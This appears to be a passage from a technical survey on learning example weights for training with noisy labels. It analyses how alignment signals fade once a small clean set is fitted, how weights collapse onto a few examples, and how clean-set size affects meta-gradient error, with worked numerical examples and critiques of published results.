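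Example weights can act in the same way, and Vicol and colleagues list example reweighting among the problems where the data don't fully determine either the model or the tuned quantities. Learning to reweight calculates new weights for every batch. In one set of runs by Ren and colleagues, training took 80,000 steps with batches of 100, for a total of 8 million weights. For CIFAR-10, only 100 clean images guided them. Meta-Weight-Net has far fewer adjustable quantities, but its weighting curve changes throughout training, and the model may retain the effects of all the curve's earlier shapes.

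This memory isn't necessarily harmful. The 90.8% was accuracy on the same 10,000 digits that guided the image, so it measures how much information reached the model, not how well it would classify new digits. Much of that information would probably be useful with 10,000 digits, but more of it would be peculiar to the examples if there were only thirty. Vicol and colleagues warn that tuning even a few quantities during continuous training may overfit the validation set.

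### The limit on what weights can memorise

Ren and colleagues argue that learning example weights overfits the clean set less than training on it directly. They describe the clean set as acting more like a regulariser, which restrains training, than like data to fit. Every update combines the gradients of training examples using non-negative weights. If the clean examples are not in the training set, the model can therefore move towards memorising one of them only if some mixture of training examples moves it in that direction.

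This protection can be strong. In the case with two training values, the weights can only produce answers between 1 and 3, so the squared error never exceeds 4. With one clean value, the average error is 1.48, which is worse than with no correction but far better than the 16 that would result from setting $c$ equal to the clean value.

Requiring non-negative weights gives less protection when the training examples affect the clean losses in many different directions. Suppose a batch has $n$ training examples whose effects on the $M$ clean losses are completely random. Wendel's theorem then gives the probability that non-negative weights can change the clean losses in any desired proportions. This probability is exactly one half when $n=2M$. For a batch of 100 and a clean set of 30, it is above 99.99%, so the requirement rules out almost nothing. For a clean set of 1,000, it is zero, because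 100 weights can't control 1,000 losses separately. Real training examples are not random in this way. Correctly labelled pictures tend to help many clean examples at once, which makes it harder to fit each one separately. But the random case shows why the protection that exists for a large clean set may disappear for a small one.

Wrong labels weaken it further. Suppose the clean set contains a dog that looks very much like a cat. In correctly labelled data, few pictures would push the model to call such an animal a dog. In noisy data, some pictures of cats are labelled "dog". They look like the clean picture and have the same label, so they get high alignment scores, and the model can use them to fit the unusual dog while becoming worse at recognising cats. The mislabelled examples that the weights are supposed to remove then help the model memorise the clean set. Likewise, in the case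 with two values, the corrupted 3 lets the model follow a clean mean that is too high.

The argument is also much weaker when the clean examples are in the training set, since their own gradients are then available. Long runs without restarts weaken it too. Each update may only be able to move the model slightly towards the clean examples, but tens of thousands of updates, each with new weights, can move it much further.

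## Why the weights stop filtering once the clean examples are fitted

Example weights depend on the model's errors on the clean set. Once the model fits the clean examples, those errors are close to zero and no longer provide the signal that separates mislabelled training examples from correct ones. With only a few dozen clean examples, this can happen while the model still makes many mistakes on other data. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues analysed the process in October 2025, using the common form of the two algorithms in which weights persist between steps and stay between 0 and 1.

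### The weight update in terms of errors

The analysis covers tasks with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a network with a single output $h(x)$. The loss on example $i$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(h(x_i)-y_i)^2$. The *residual* is the amount by which the output misses the label:

$$r_i=h(x_i)-y_i .$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $g_i=r_i\nabla h(x_i)$. Putting this into the alignment score gives

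$$a_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_i\;K(x_i,x^c_j)\;r^c_j,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla h(x)\cdot\nabla h(x').$$

The function $K$ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step that raises the output for one example also raises it for another. $K$ is usually large and positive for two similar pictures of dogs, since what the model learns from one carries over to the other.

Suppose dogs have the label $+1$ and cats $-1$, and the model's output is 0.2 for every picture. A dog picture from the clean set then has a residual of $-0.8$, and a training picture of a dog mislabelled as a cat has a residual of $1.2$. If the kernel value for the pair is 0.5, the clean picture contributes $1.2\times0.5\times(-0.8)=-0.48$ to the sum, which lowers the weight of the mislabelled picture. Later in training, the output might be 0.99 for the clean picture and 0.9 for the mislabelled one.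 If the kernel value is still 0.5, the contribution is now $1.9\times0.5\times(-0.01)=-0.0095$, about fifty times smaller, even though the model's output for the mislabelled picture is further from the false label.

If all the clean residuals are zero, every alignment score is zero, whatever the training labels are. The same scores determine how Meta-Weight-Net updates its weighting curve, so the curve stops changing too. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) also derives the update's dependence on these scores.

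### Three phases of training

Zhang and colleagues prove that training goes through three phases. They assume that the network is fully connected and very wide, so each parameter moves only slightly and the kernel stays almost constant, and that the network's output starts at zero for every input. They also assume that the kernel separates the classes, meaning that $K$ is greater than some positive number $\gamma$ for two examples with the same true class and less than $-\gamma$ for two examples from different classes.

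In the first phase, *alignment*, the weights move from one half to 0 or 1. Since all outputs start at zero, each residual is minus the label, and the score is close to

$$a_i\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_i\,y^c_j\,K(x_i,x^c_j).$$

For a correctly labelled training example, every term is greater than $\gamma$. For a mislabelled one, every term is less than $-\gamma$. All the correct examples therefore gain weight and all the mislabelled ones lose it. This phase ends by step

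$$T_1=1+\frac{1}{M\alpha\eta\gamma},$$

where $M$ is the number of clean examples, $\alpha$ is the model's learning rate, $\eta$ is the step size for the weights and $\gamma$ is the separation between the classes. (Zhang and colleagues write $m$ for $M$ and use $\alpha$ and $\eta$ the other way round, which leaves the product the same.) Each step moves a weight by at least about $M\alpha\eta\gamma$, and it has to move by one half. The formula allows twice the number of steps this requires, plus one, which leaves room for approximation errors.

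The theorem also requires $\alpha\eta$ to stay fixed, so $\eta$ grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. With a low enough learning rate, the weights then reach 0 or 1 before the model has learned much.

The formula makes this phase longer for a smaller clean set only because Zhang and colleagues add up the clean losses when they derive the update, although they define the objective as an average. With $\alpha\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the sum gives 2 steps for 1,000 clean examples and about 34 for 30, and increasing $\eta$ could make the smaller set as fast. If the losses are averaged instead, $M$ cancels and the phase takes about 1,000 steps at the same values, whatever the size of the clean set.

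During the second phase, *filtering*, the mislabelled examples stay at weight 0 and the correct ones at 1. The model therefore trains only on correct labels, and its residuals on those examples shrink by at least a constant factor at each step. The proof that the clean residuals also shrink requires either that the clean examples are among these training examples or that the model generalises to them.

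The third phase, *post-filtering*, begins when the signal is no larger than the errors in the approximation, roughly when

$$\gamma\sum_{j=1}^{M}|r^c_j|\;\lesssim\; d^{-1/4}+\alpha,$$

where $d$ is the width of the network and $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. After that, the theorem no longer guarantees that mislabelled examples keep zero weight. The error from finite width falls slowly: halving it takes a network 16 times as wide.

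The sum on the left has fewer terms when the clean set is small, so the inequality seems to imply that filtering will end sooner. This is uncertain, because the constants left out of the inequality may also depend on $M$. A simpler reason to expect filtering to end sooner is that a small set is easier to fit. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 21% chance of classifying 30 random clean examples all correctly, but almost no chance with 1,000. Its clean loss can therefore be close to zero while it still misclassifies 5% of new examples.

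### What the separation assumption hides

Under the separation assumption, a single clean example is enough to find every wrong label in the training set. If that example is a picture of a dog, the sign of the kernel shows which training pictures are dogs, and comparing this with their labels reveals the errors. The theorem therefore assumes away the main difficulty with a tiny clean set, which is that a few examples may not resemble the rest of the data.

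In practice, two pictures from different classes may still have a positive kernel value. Zhang and colleagues show that the values can be separated around a constant other than zero, as long as the clean residuals average close to zero.

That condition can easily fail in a small sample. Suppose the kernel value is 1.1 for two pictures of the same class and 0.9 for two of different classes. With 15 clean dogs and 15 clean cats, correct training examples start with a score of $0.1$ and mislabelled ones with $-0.1$. With 18 dogs and 12 cats, a training picture of a cat with the correct label scores

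$$-\frac{18\times0.9-12\times1.1}{30}=-0.1,$$

and the same picture with the label "dog" scores $+0.1$. The method now removes the correctly labelled cats and keeps the mislabelled ones. In this example, a split of 17 to 13 or worse is enough to reverse the scores for one class, and random draws of thirty from two equally common classes produce such a split 58% of the time. Choosing equal numbers from each class prevents this at the start. The imbalance can return later if the model fits the clean examples of one class sooner than those of the other.

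Zhang and colleagues warn that the weight updates are easily disturbed when the clean set is small. They prove that a balanced clean set makes one such disturbance, a constant shift in the kernel sums, negligible compared with the signal in the limit as the clean set grows. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee this for thirty examples.

### How mislabelled examples can regain weight

The theorem shows only where the guarantee ends, not whether mislabelled examples regain weight after that. With squared loss, they can regain it if the output for a clean example overshoots its label. Suppose the output for the clean dog rises to 1.02, past its label of 1, so that its residual becomes $+0.02$. The mislabelled dog now contributes $1.9\times0.5\times0.02=+0.019$ and gains weight, because learning its false label would pull the clean output back down. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for image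 classifiers, the output cannot overshoot because a predicted probability never exceeds 1, but the signal still fades.

Even a small weight on a mislabelled example can matter at this stage. A mislabelled example with a weight of 0.05 and a residual of 1.9 enters the update with a factor of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, while a correct example with full weight and a residual of 0.01 enters with a factor of 0.01.

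The weighting also partly corrects itself. As the model learns a wrong label, its outputs for similar clean examples get worse, so their residuals grow again and the mislabelled example's score turns negative. This requires similar examples in the clean set. If the set has thirty pictures from ten classes, many mislabelled pictures will have no close match, and the model may memorise their labels with almost no change in the clean loss.

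The fading signal affects learning to reweight differently, because Ren and colleagues rescale the weights in each batch. If all the clean residuals shrank by the same factor, the rescaling would leave the weights unchanged. In practice, the model fits some clean examples sooner than others. Suppose that 28 of 30 clean examples have residuals of size 0.01 and the other two have residuals of size 0.5. If the kernel values are equal, those two supply 78% of the signal. They then largely determine which training examples the model learns from, even if they are unusual pictures or mislabeled.

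Zhang and colleagues tracked the weight of each training example in an experiment with two classes of MNIST digits and found the three predicted phases. Late in training, the weights of mislabelled digits drifted slightly above zero and changed only slowly, which the researchers say can lead to overfitting to the wrong labels. The drift was small, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the order of the phases than for the last phase doing much damage. The researchers do not give the size of the clean set, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would make the drift start sooner.

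### Whether weights affect the final model at all

The earlier result that reweighting may not improve on equal weights raises a more basic doubt. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this result in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights). They were studying differences between training and test data, but the mathematics also applies to wrong labels.

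The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Suppose the model has three parameters that all start at zero, and two training examples. The first example has the input $(1,0,0)$ and the correct label $1$, and the second has the input $(0,1,0)$ and the false label $-1$. With squared loss, the first example changes only the first parameter and the second changes only the second. As long as both weights are positive, training ends at $(1,-1,0)$, which fits both labels. Giving the false label a weight of 0.01 makes the model learn it about 100 times more slowly but doesn't change the end point. Training ends at $(1,0,0)$ instead only if that weight is exactly zero.

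In a linear model, every training step moves the parameters by a linear combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one set of parameters that fits all the labels. The example weights affect the path and speed of training but not this solution. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide networks with squared loss, where the difference between the outputs of models trained with and without the weights shrinks as the width grows. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, they show that the weights do not affect the final decision boundary either. A penalty on large parameter changes alters the outcome only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training labels closely.

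Experiments with ordinary networks agree. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gave some classes up to 256 times as much weight as others. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect eventually disappeared. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examined the early effect with four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With equal weights, the network took about 183 steps to tell the two rare classes apart, whereas with more weight on the rare classes it could tell all four classes apart by about step 70. In the paper's simplified model of such a network, both kinds of training end at the same fit. Reweighting can therefore help if training stops early, even when it makes no difference in the long run.

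Zhang and colleagues reply that the proof by Zhai and colleagues assumes every weight converges to a strictly positive value and ignores the guidance from the clean set. In their own theorem, mislabelled examples have a weight of exactly zero during filtering, so the earlier result does not apply.

This reply holds only while the filtering lasts, because the result of Zhai and colleagues depends on where the weights settle. If mislabelled examples regain weight in the last phase and all the weights settle above zero, a wide enough network trained with squared loss will eventually fit every wrong label, even if the filtering was perfect earlier. Fitting them may take a very long time if the regained weights are small, so the outcome in practice depends on when training stops.

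### Meta-Weight-Net's losses late in training

Meta-Weight-Net is more exposed to this problem because its sigmoid output is always above zero. With noisy labels, its weighting curve also usually gives low-loss examples more weight, which creates a feedback loop where a mislabelled example gains weight as the model memorises it and its loss falls. The clean loss may change the curve in response, but only if the memorised examples affect the model's outputs for the clean ones.

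In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare Meta-Weight-Net's test accuracy at its best and last epochs (passes through the training data). "Random" noise replaces a label with any other class, while "class-specific" noise replaces it with a particular one, such as "truck" for "automobile". The last column, taken from the main part of their paper, gives the accuracy of ordinary training with equal weights.

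| Data and noise | Best epoch | Last epoch | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 91.2 | 85.8 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 85.6 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% class-specific | 88.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 67.5 | 63.0 | 58.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 58.2 | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-specific | 53.4 | 45.3 | 42.7 |

Accuracy fell by 4.5 to 11.7 percentage points from the best epoch to the last. On CIFAR-10, Meta-Weight-Net ended below equal weighting in all three settings, by as much as 7.2 points, but it stayed ahead on CIFAR-100.

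The comparison with equal weighting is less certain than the fall itself. The equal-weight figures are identical to those in *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2021), whose table does not list the epoch. If they are not from the last epoch, the final accuracy with equal weighting may have been lower than these figures. Zhang and colleagues also do not explain how they chose the best epoch. If they used test accuracy, the best-epoch figures are somewhat too high.

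The fall is consistent with a fading signal but does not prove that this was the cause. Zhang and colleagues do not report Meta-Weight-Net's clean loss or its weights over time, so we cannot rule out that the weights overfitted the clean examples, or that the curve never separated wrong labels from difficult pictures. The networks also differ from those in the theorem because they were ResNet-34 image classifiers with ten or a hundred classes instead of two.

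The clean set was also large. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments replace the nested update with a feature-based method that takes less compute. For every dataset in these experiments, they set aside 2,000 clean examples, or 200 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for CIFAR-100. They did not repeat the experiments with only a few dozen clean examples, which the model could fit much sooner.

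## How the weights collapse onto a few training examples

Example weights can also fail through *weight collapse*, in which nearly all the weight ends up on a few training examples. The model then learns almost nothing from the rest, including thousands with correct labels. This can happen even with a large clean set. With a small one, collapse can happen faster, and which examples keep their weight depends more on chance.

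### Effective sample size

To measure concentration, divide each weight by the total, so that the normalised weights $q_i$ add up to one. The *effective sample size* is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

For weights that add up to 1, the effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of examples when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single example has all the weight. Suppose one example in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight and the other 63 share the rest equally, with $1/84$ each. The squares add up to $1/16+63/84^2=1/14$, so the effective sample size is 14.

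The name comes from the variance of the weighted average gradient. If each example's gradient is the right direction plus independent noise with variance $v$, the average has variance $v\sum_i q_i^2=v/n_{\text{eff}}$, so a training step on this batch is as noisy as a step on 14 equally weighted examples.

Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, discuss the formula's use in importance sampling, where statisticians draw samples from one distribution and weight them to represent another. They warn that the formula depends only on the weights, not the samples. Two nearly identical photographs with equal weights therefore count as two examples, although the second adds little information.

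A high effective sample size doesn't mean the weights are good. The no-correction baseline has the highest possible value because it weights all examples equally. If 40% of the labels are wrong, a perfect filter lowers the value to 60% of the training set's size. The weights have collapsed when the effective sample size falls far below the number of correctly labelled examples.

Some papers instead report the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i$. The exponential of the entropy also gives a number of examples between 1 and the total, but a single heavy weight affects it less. For the batch above, it is 39 rather than 14.

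### When the weights move faster than the model

Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, attribute collapse to updating the model and the example weights together, a shortcut that makes reweighting computationally feasible. Because the model isn't fully retrained between weight updates, it may be far from fully trained when its gradients are used to update the weights.

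The weights in their analysis always add up to one. The update, called mirror descent, multiplies each weight by an exponential factor and then rescales:

$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta b_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta b_j}},\qquad b_i=g_i\cdot H(w)^{-1}\nabla G(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size for the weights, $H(w)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, and $b_i$ is the alignment score adjusted for this curvature. The adjusted score estimates how the weight would affect a fully trained model, not just the next training step. If $H(w)$ is the identity matrix, $b_i$ is the ordinary alignment score $a_i$.

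Suppose first that the model stands still and all the training losses have the same curvature. The scores $b_i$ then never change, and after $k$ updates each weight is proportional to its starting value times $e^{k\eta b_i}$. Take three training examples with scores of 1.0, 0.4 and $-0.8$, equal starting weights and $\eta=0.1$. After 10 updates the weights are 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. After 100 updates the top example has 99.75% of the weight. Any lead grows exponentially, so even a tiny one is eventually enough to take everything, and only examples tied for the highest score can share the weight. (The proposition as printed selects the largest hypergradient, but the formula in its proof selects the smallest, which corresponds to the highest score.)

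When the curvatures differ, the scores change with the weights, and more than one example can survive. The weights can settle only if all the surviving examples have the same score, since otherwise the higher-scoring ones would keep gaining. Write $v$ for $H(w)^{-1}\nabla G$, which has one entry for each of the model's $p$ parameters. If $\ell$ examples survive with a common score $c$, then

$$g_i\cdot v=c\quad\text{for each of the } \ell \text{ survivors}.$$

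For gradients without special structure, these equations have no non-zero solution $v$ when $\ell>p$, so at most $p$ weights can stay above zero. In simulations with five training examples and three parameters, only one weight stayed above zero for most random starting points.

This bound has several limits. Ivanova and Ablin could not prove that the weights always settle, and some of their simulations kept oscillating. The argument also applies only when the clean gradient is non-zero, because once the model fits the clean set perfectly, every score is zero and any set of weights can persist. Most importantly, the bound rules nothing out when there are more parameters than training examples. An image classifier with millions of parameters and 50,000 training images could keep all 50,000 weights above zero without violating it.

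When the model and the weights are trained together, the outcome depends on how fast each changes. If the model adapts much faster than the weights, it stays close to its fully trained state, and the weights follow nearly the same path as they would with full retraining. If the weights change much faster, they reach their sparse limit before the model has changed much, and the model then trains on the few examples that still have weight. The proofs assume that the training loss has a single minimum, which rules out ordinary neural networks. The result for fast weights also assumes that the weights always converge.

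### Tests on regression and handwritten digits

Ivanova and Ablin illustrated this collapse with a two-dimensional regression problem. The 500 training points came from two clusters, each with a different linear relation between input and output, and the 100 clean points came from only one of them. The ideal weights are equal on the matching cluster and zero on the other. Fully retraining the model after each weight update produced weights close to this ideal. When the model and weights changed together, only a few points kept any weight, and the estimated relation was less accurate.

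The clean set had 100 points for a model with two parameters, so it was not too small for this task. The weights also collapsed when the researchers replaced mirror descent with gradient descent on weights computed with a sigmoid and rescaled to add up to one. Between updates 1,000 and 5,000, the weights picked out the right cluster without being sparse, and fully training a model with them would have given a good result. But the actual model lagged behind the weights, which had collapsed by the time it settled.

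The second test used 8,000 MNIST digits and a linear classifier, with 90% of the labels replaced by a random wrong one and 800 left correct. Each of the ten labels is then equally likely whatever digit the image shows, so the training labels alone contain no information about the digits, and the clean validation digits are the only evidence of which labels to trust.

The researchers varied the ratio of the weights' step size to the model's learning rate and ran 12,000 updates each time.

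| Ratio | Weights | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 0.1 | Hardly changed from equal | About 10%, as good as guessing |
| 0.1 to 100 | Spread over the correctly labelled digits | Close to training on only the 800 correct labels |
| Far above 100 | Very sparse, down to one digit | Lower |

Training at a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as at 100, so the fast settings in the working range are close to those that cause collapse.

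Accuracy may also fall at the highest ratios because the model was trained less. Ivanova and Ablin capped the weights' step size at 1 and the model's learning rate at 0.01, so they could reach ratios above 100 only by lowering the model's learning rate. At a ratio of 10,000 it was 0.0001, and the same 12,000 updates trained the model much less. Another set of runs avoids this problem by keeping the model's learning rate fixed. In those runs, raising the weights' step size was enough to make the weights sparse and worsen performance.

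The paper also gives the wrong reference value for the entropy of perfect weights. It uses one tenth of $\ln 8000$, or about 0.9, but equal weights on 800 digits have an entropy of $\ln 800$, or about 6.7. An entropy of 0.9 corresponds to fewer than three digits, so a run that matched the paper's reference would already have collapsed.

The bound on how many examples keep some weight is too loose to explain this experiment. A linear classifier for ten classes of 28-by-28-pixel images has about 7,850 parameters, so the bound would let almost all 8,000 digits keep some weight. The collapse to one digit is closer to what happens when curvatures are equal, but it needs an explanation that doesn't depend on counting parameters.

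### Winner takes most

Du, Zhao and Li provide one, based on their rule that a weight grows only if its alignment score exceeds the weighted average $\bar a$. The rule comes from dividing the weights by their sum $S$. Raising $w_i$ increases that example's share $q_i=w_i/S$ and shrinks all the others, so

$$\frac{\partial G(\hat\theta)}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{\alpha}{S}\,(a_i-\bar a),\qquad \bar a=\sum_k q_k a_k .$$

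As the high-scoring examples gain weight, they pull the average up. If the scores $a_i$ stay fixed and the weights move continuously, the average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar a}{dt}=\frac{1}{S^2}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2,$$

where time is measured in units that absorb the step sizes and the sum leaves out weights held at their minimum. This rate is never negative, so the threshold can only rise.

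With the same three scores as before, the average starts at 0.2, so the example that scores 0.4 gains weight at first. By the time the normalised weights are about 0.52, 0.38 and 0.10, the average has risen to 0.59. The example still scores 0.4, which is now below the average, so it loses weight.

Du, Zhao and Li prove that this concentration continues until one example holds all or nearly all of the weight. Their theorem assumes that the alignment scores stay constant, that a single example has the highest score, and that each weight can change independently. If weights can fall to zero, the top example holds all the weight after a finite time. If there is a positive minimum weight, the top example's share still approaches 100%, but slowly. Once all the other examples are at the minimum, their combined share falls in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$ in the long run, so the time $t$ must grow about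 eightfold for that share to halve.

A short calculation explains why the dynamics have this end point. One small step with normalised weights lowers the clean loss by about

$$\alpha\sum_i q_i a_i=\alpha\bar a .$$

A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the best choice for a single small step is to put all the weight on the top-scoring example. Over many steps, spreading the weight is useful because different examples contain different information and averaging them reduces noise, but the one-step look-ahead does not account for this. The same reasoning applies to mirror descent when the model is held fixed.

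Training examples compete for weight when the weights must add up to a fixed total. The analysis by Zhang, Holtz and colleagues has no fixed total, so a thousand helpful examples can all reach a weight of 1. Learning to reweight does fix the total, but an example with twice the score gets only twice the weight, and this advantage doesn't carry over to the next step. Its weights collapse mainly when few examples in a batch have positive scores, or when one score is far larger than the others.

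### How concentrated real weights become

In practice, alignment scores change during training. As the model starts to fit the top example, that example's gradient shrinks and its score falls, so others can overtake it. A weighting network also tends to give similar examples similar weights, so it can't easily give one example much more weight than others like it. Du, Zhao and Li list both as reasons why weights in practice don't reach the theorem's extreme.

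In experiments training image classifiers on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures, the largest normalised weight in a batch of 64 or 256 rose during training to between 1/20 and 1/4. With equal weights, it would have been 1/64 or 1/256. The average weight before normalisation fell, as one would expect if the weights of most examples were shrinking.

If one example in a batch of 64 has a quarter of the weight, the effective sample size is at most 14, and it is lower if the other 63 examples have unequal weights. If that one example has a twentieth of the weight, the limit is 59. The measured range therefore runs from mild concentration to an effective loss of more than three quarters of the batch.

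The largest weight peaked lower in larger batches, partly because each example starts with a smaller share of the weight. Concentrating the weight on a few examples also makes the updates to the weighting network noisier, which is why Du, Zhao and Li recommend large batches.

The paper's formula for converting the variance of the weights to the effective sample size mistakenly omits a factor equal to the batch size, which Martino and Elvira include. It would give 61 instead of 14 for the example above. The error doesn't affect the curves that Du, Zhao and Li plot, which use the direct formula.

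These weights became concentrated even with fairly large clean validation sets, which had between 171 and 1,439 pictures. The largest, from a bird-recognition benchmark called Waterbirds, was used with a training set of only 1,978 pictures, so a shortage of clean examples can't be the main cause there. However, these experiments dealt with synthetic pictures and differences between training and test data, not with wrong labels.

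Concentration within batches is also less severe than collapse over a whole training set. If one example received all the weight in every batch of 64, a pass through 50,000 examples would still train on about 780 of them. When all the weights in the training set share one total, as in the digit experiment, a single example can dominate every update.

### What collapse does to the trained model

When only a few training examples keep significant weight, the model fits their peculiarities. In the regression experiment, about 250 training points came from the right cluster, so most of the useful data went unused. If the task were to estimate an average, using 2 equally weighted values instead of 250 would make the variance of the error 125 times as large. This comparison is rough because it treats the remaining examples as a random sample, which they are not.

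Collapse also makes a single mislabelled example more harmful, because if it is the only example left with any weight, it determines the whole update. Moderate sparsity is less of a concern, since losing some correct examples did no harm in the early data-cleaning experiments.

A model trained while the example weights are being learned can perform better than the final weights would suggest. In the digit experiment where the weights collapsed onto a single example, Ivanova and Ablin found much higher accuracy than a model trained on that digit alone would reach, because the model had already learned from many digits before the collapse. Vicol and colleagues found the same lasting effect of earlier weights with artificial images. Acceptable accuracy therefore doesn't rule out collapse, and the final weights may be useless for training a new model.

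Using the weights only to rank examples avoids part of the problem. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train a network to rate training text for language models, with weights that add up to one in each batch. For the final training run, they discard the lowest-rated text and weight the rest equally, so the effective sample size is the number of texts they keep, however uneven the ratings were.

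But the ranking of examples by weight can itself deteriorate. Du, Li and Yang mixed 2,575 school mathematics problems with 1,125 unsafe examples, each a harmful request with a harmful answer, and used 100 clean examples to train a weighting network. They then measured what proportion of the 1,125 lowest-weighted examples were unsafe. With ScaleBiO, the method that replaces the look-ahead with a penalty term, the proportion rose at first and then fell to about 60%, compared with 30% for a random ranking. Over the same period, the median and both quartiles of the weights moved towards zero. When most weights are nearly zero, little difference remains between the weights of good and bad examples.

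This experiment also tests the one-hot theorem more closely. In one version, Du, Li and Yang trained the language models first, then held them fixed while training the weighting network. Each example's score was the difference between its losses under two fixed models, so the scores were constant, as the theorem assumes. The ranking was good almost immediately but again got worse over time. Replacing the competitive loss with one that predicts each example's score separately gave 98.58%. The clean set was the same size in both cases, so the decline came from the loss.

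### What a small clean set adds

None of the mechanisms above requires a small clean set. Even if the clean gradient were exactly right, normalised weights that move much faster than the model would concentrate on the top-scoring example. The size of the clean set has more influence on which example that is than on whether the weights collapse.

If all the correctly labelled examples are equally useful, they would have equal scores and share the weight given unlimited clean data, but with only $M$ clean examples their scores differ by chance. These differences are proportional to $1/\sqrt M$, so they are about 5.8 times as large with 30 clean examples as with 1,000. Under mirror descent with constant scores, the time one example takes to gain a given lead over another is inversely proportional to the difference in their scores. The weights would therefore collapse about 5.8 times as fast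 with the smaller set, onto an example that is no better than the others. If the true scores differ widely, the size of the clean set has less effect on the speed of collapse.

A small clean set also makes it harder to tell sparse weights from well-spread ones. A small training step changes the losses on the $M$ clean examples by a weighted average of the changes that each training example would cause alone. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most $M+1$ training examples are enough to produce the same average. With 30 clean examples, any weighting of 50,000 training examples can therefore be replaced by a weighting of at most 31 of them that has the same effect on every clean loss. The two weightings may affect new examples quite differently, but the clean losses don't show the difference. With 1,000 clean examples, matching all the clean losses may take up to 1,001 training examples.

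The risk is greater when the clean examples are also in the training set. In the earlier case with gradients of length 1, each of ten clean examples scored 0.145 and an ordinary correct example scored 0.05. After 100 mirror-descent updates with $\eta=1$ and constant scores, the weight of each clean example relative to an ordinary one grows by a factor of $e^{9.5}$, or about 13,000. In a training set of 500, the ten clean examples would have more than 99% of the weight, so the model would in effect train on them alone. With 1,000 clean examples, the difference in scores is only 0.00095, and the same 100 updates increase the relative weight by about 10%.

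A small clean set also makes the alignment scores fade sooner, which slows all changes to the weights. This could stop a collapse before it is complete, though it would also preserve any concentration that had already built up. It is unclear whether this slowing or the push toward collapse is stronger in practice. Du, Zhao and Li also tested five clean images per class, but they reported only the accuracy of the trained models, not how concentrated the weights became.

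## How a small clean set makes the meta-gradient noisy

A method that learns example weights compares each training example with only $M$ clean examples, and often with just a batch of them at each step, though ideally it would use every correctly labelled example that the task could produce. Noise from drawing batches changes at every step, so much of it averages out over training, but error from the choice of clean set remains because the same examples guide the weights throughout.

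### Batch noise and clean-set error

Write $s_{ij}=\nabla f^c_j\cdot g_i$ for the score that training example $i$ would get from clean example $j$ alone. Across all possible clean examples, this has a mean $\mu$, the score that unlimited clean data would give, and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the clean set is a random sample of $M$ examples, and each step averages the scores over a batch of $m$ of them without repeats. The expected squared error of the alignment score is then

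$$\underbrace{\sigma^2\Big(\frac1m-\frac1M\Big)}_{\text{batch noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{M}}_{\text{clean-set error}}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Averaging over 100 steps, while the model changes little, divides the batch noise by 100 and leaves the clean-set error as it was. In units of $\sigma^2$:

| Clean set | Clean batch | Batch noise in one step | Clean-set error | Total after 100 steps |
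|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

In a single step, a batch of 10 gives an equally inaccurate meta-gradient whether it is drawn from 1,000 clean examples or 30. After 100 steps, the error is about 17 times as large with the smaller set.

Ren and colleagues suggest using the whole clean set as the batch when the set is small, as in the last row. The scores then look steady from one step to the next but can still be wrong.

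The clean-set error changes as the model learns, because all the gradients change, but the errors at neighbouring steps are closely related because they come from the same examples. The formula also assumes that the clean examples have not yet influenced the model. Once they have, the true error is probably larger, because the model has partly adapted to them.

### The chance of a wrong sign

With the whole clean set in use, the alignment score has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt M$. If it is roughly normally distributed, its sign is wrong with probability

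$$\Phi\Big(-\sqrt M\,\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The columns below show three values of the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$, which measures how much evidence one clean example provides.

| Clean examples | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 26% | 5.7% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 16% | 2.3% | negligible |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | negligible | negligible |

If the ratio is halved, reaching the same error rate takes four times as many clean examples. With ten examples, the normal approximation is rough, especially if a few have much larger gradients than the rest.

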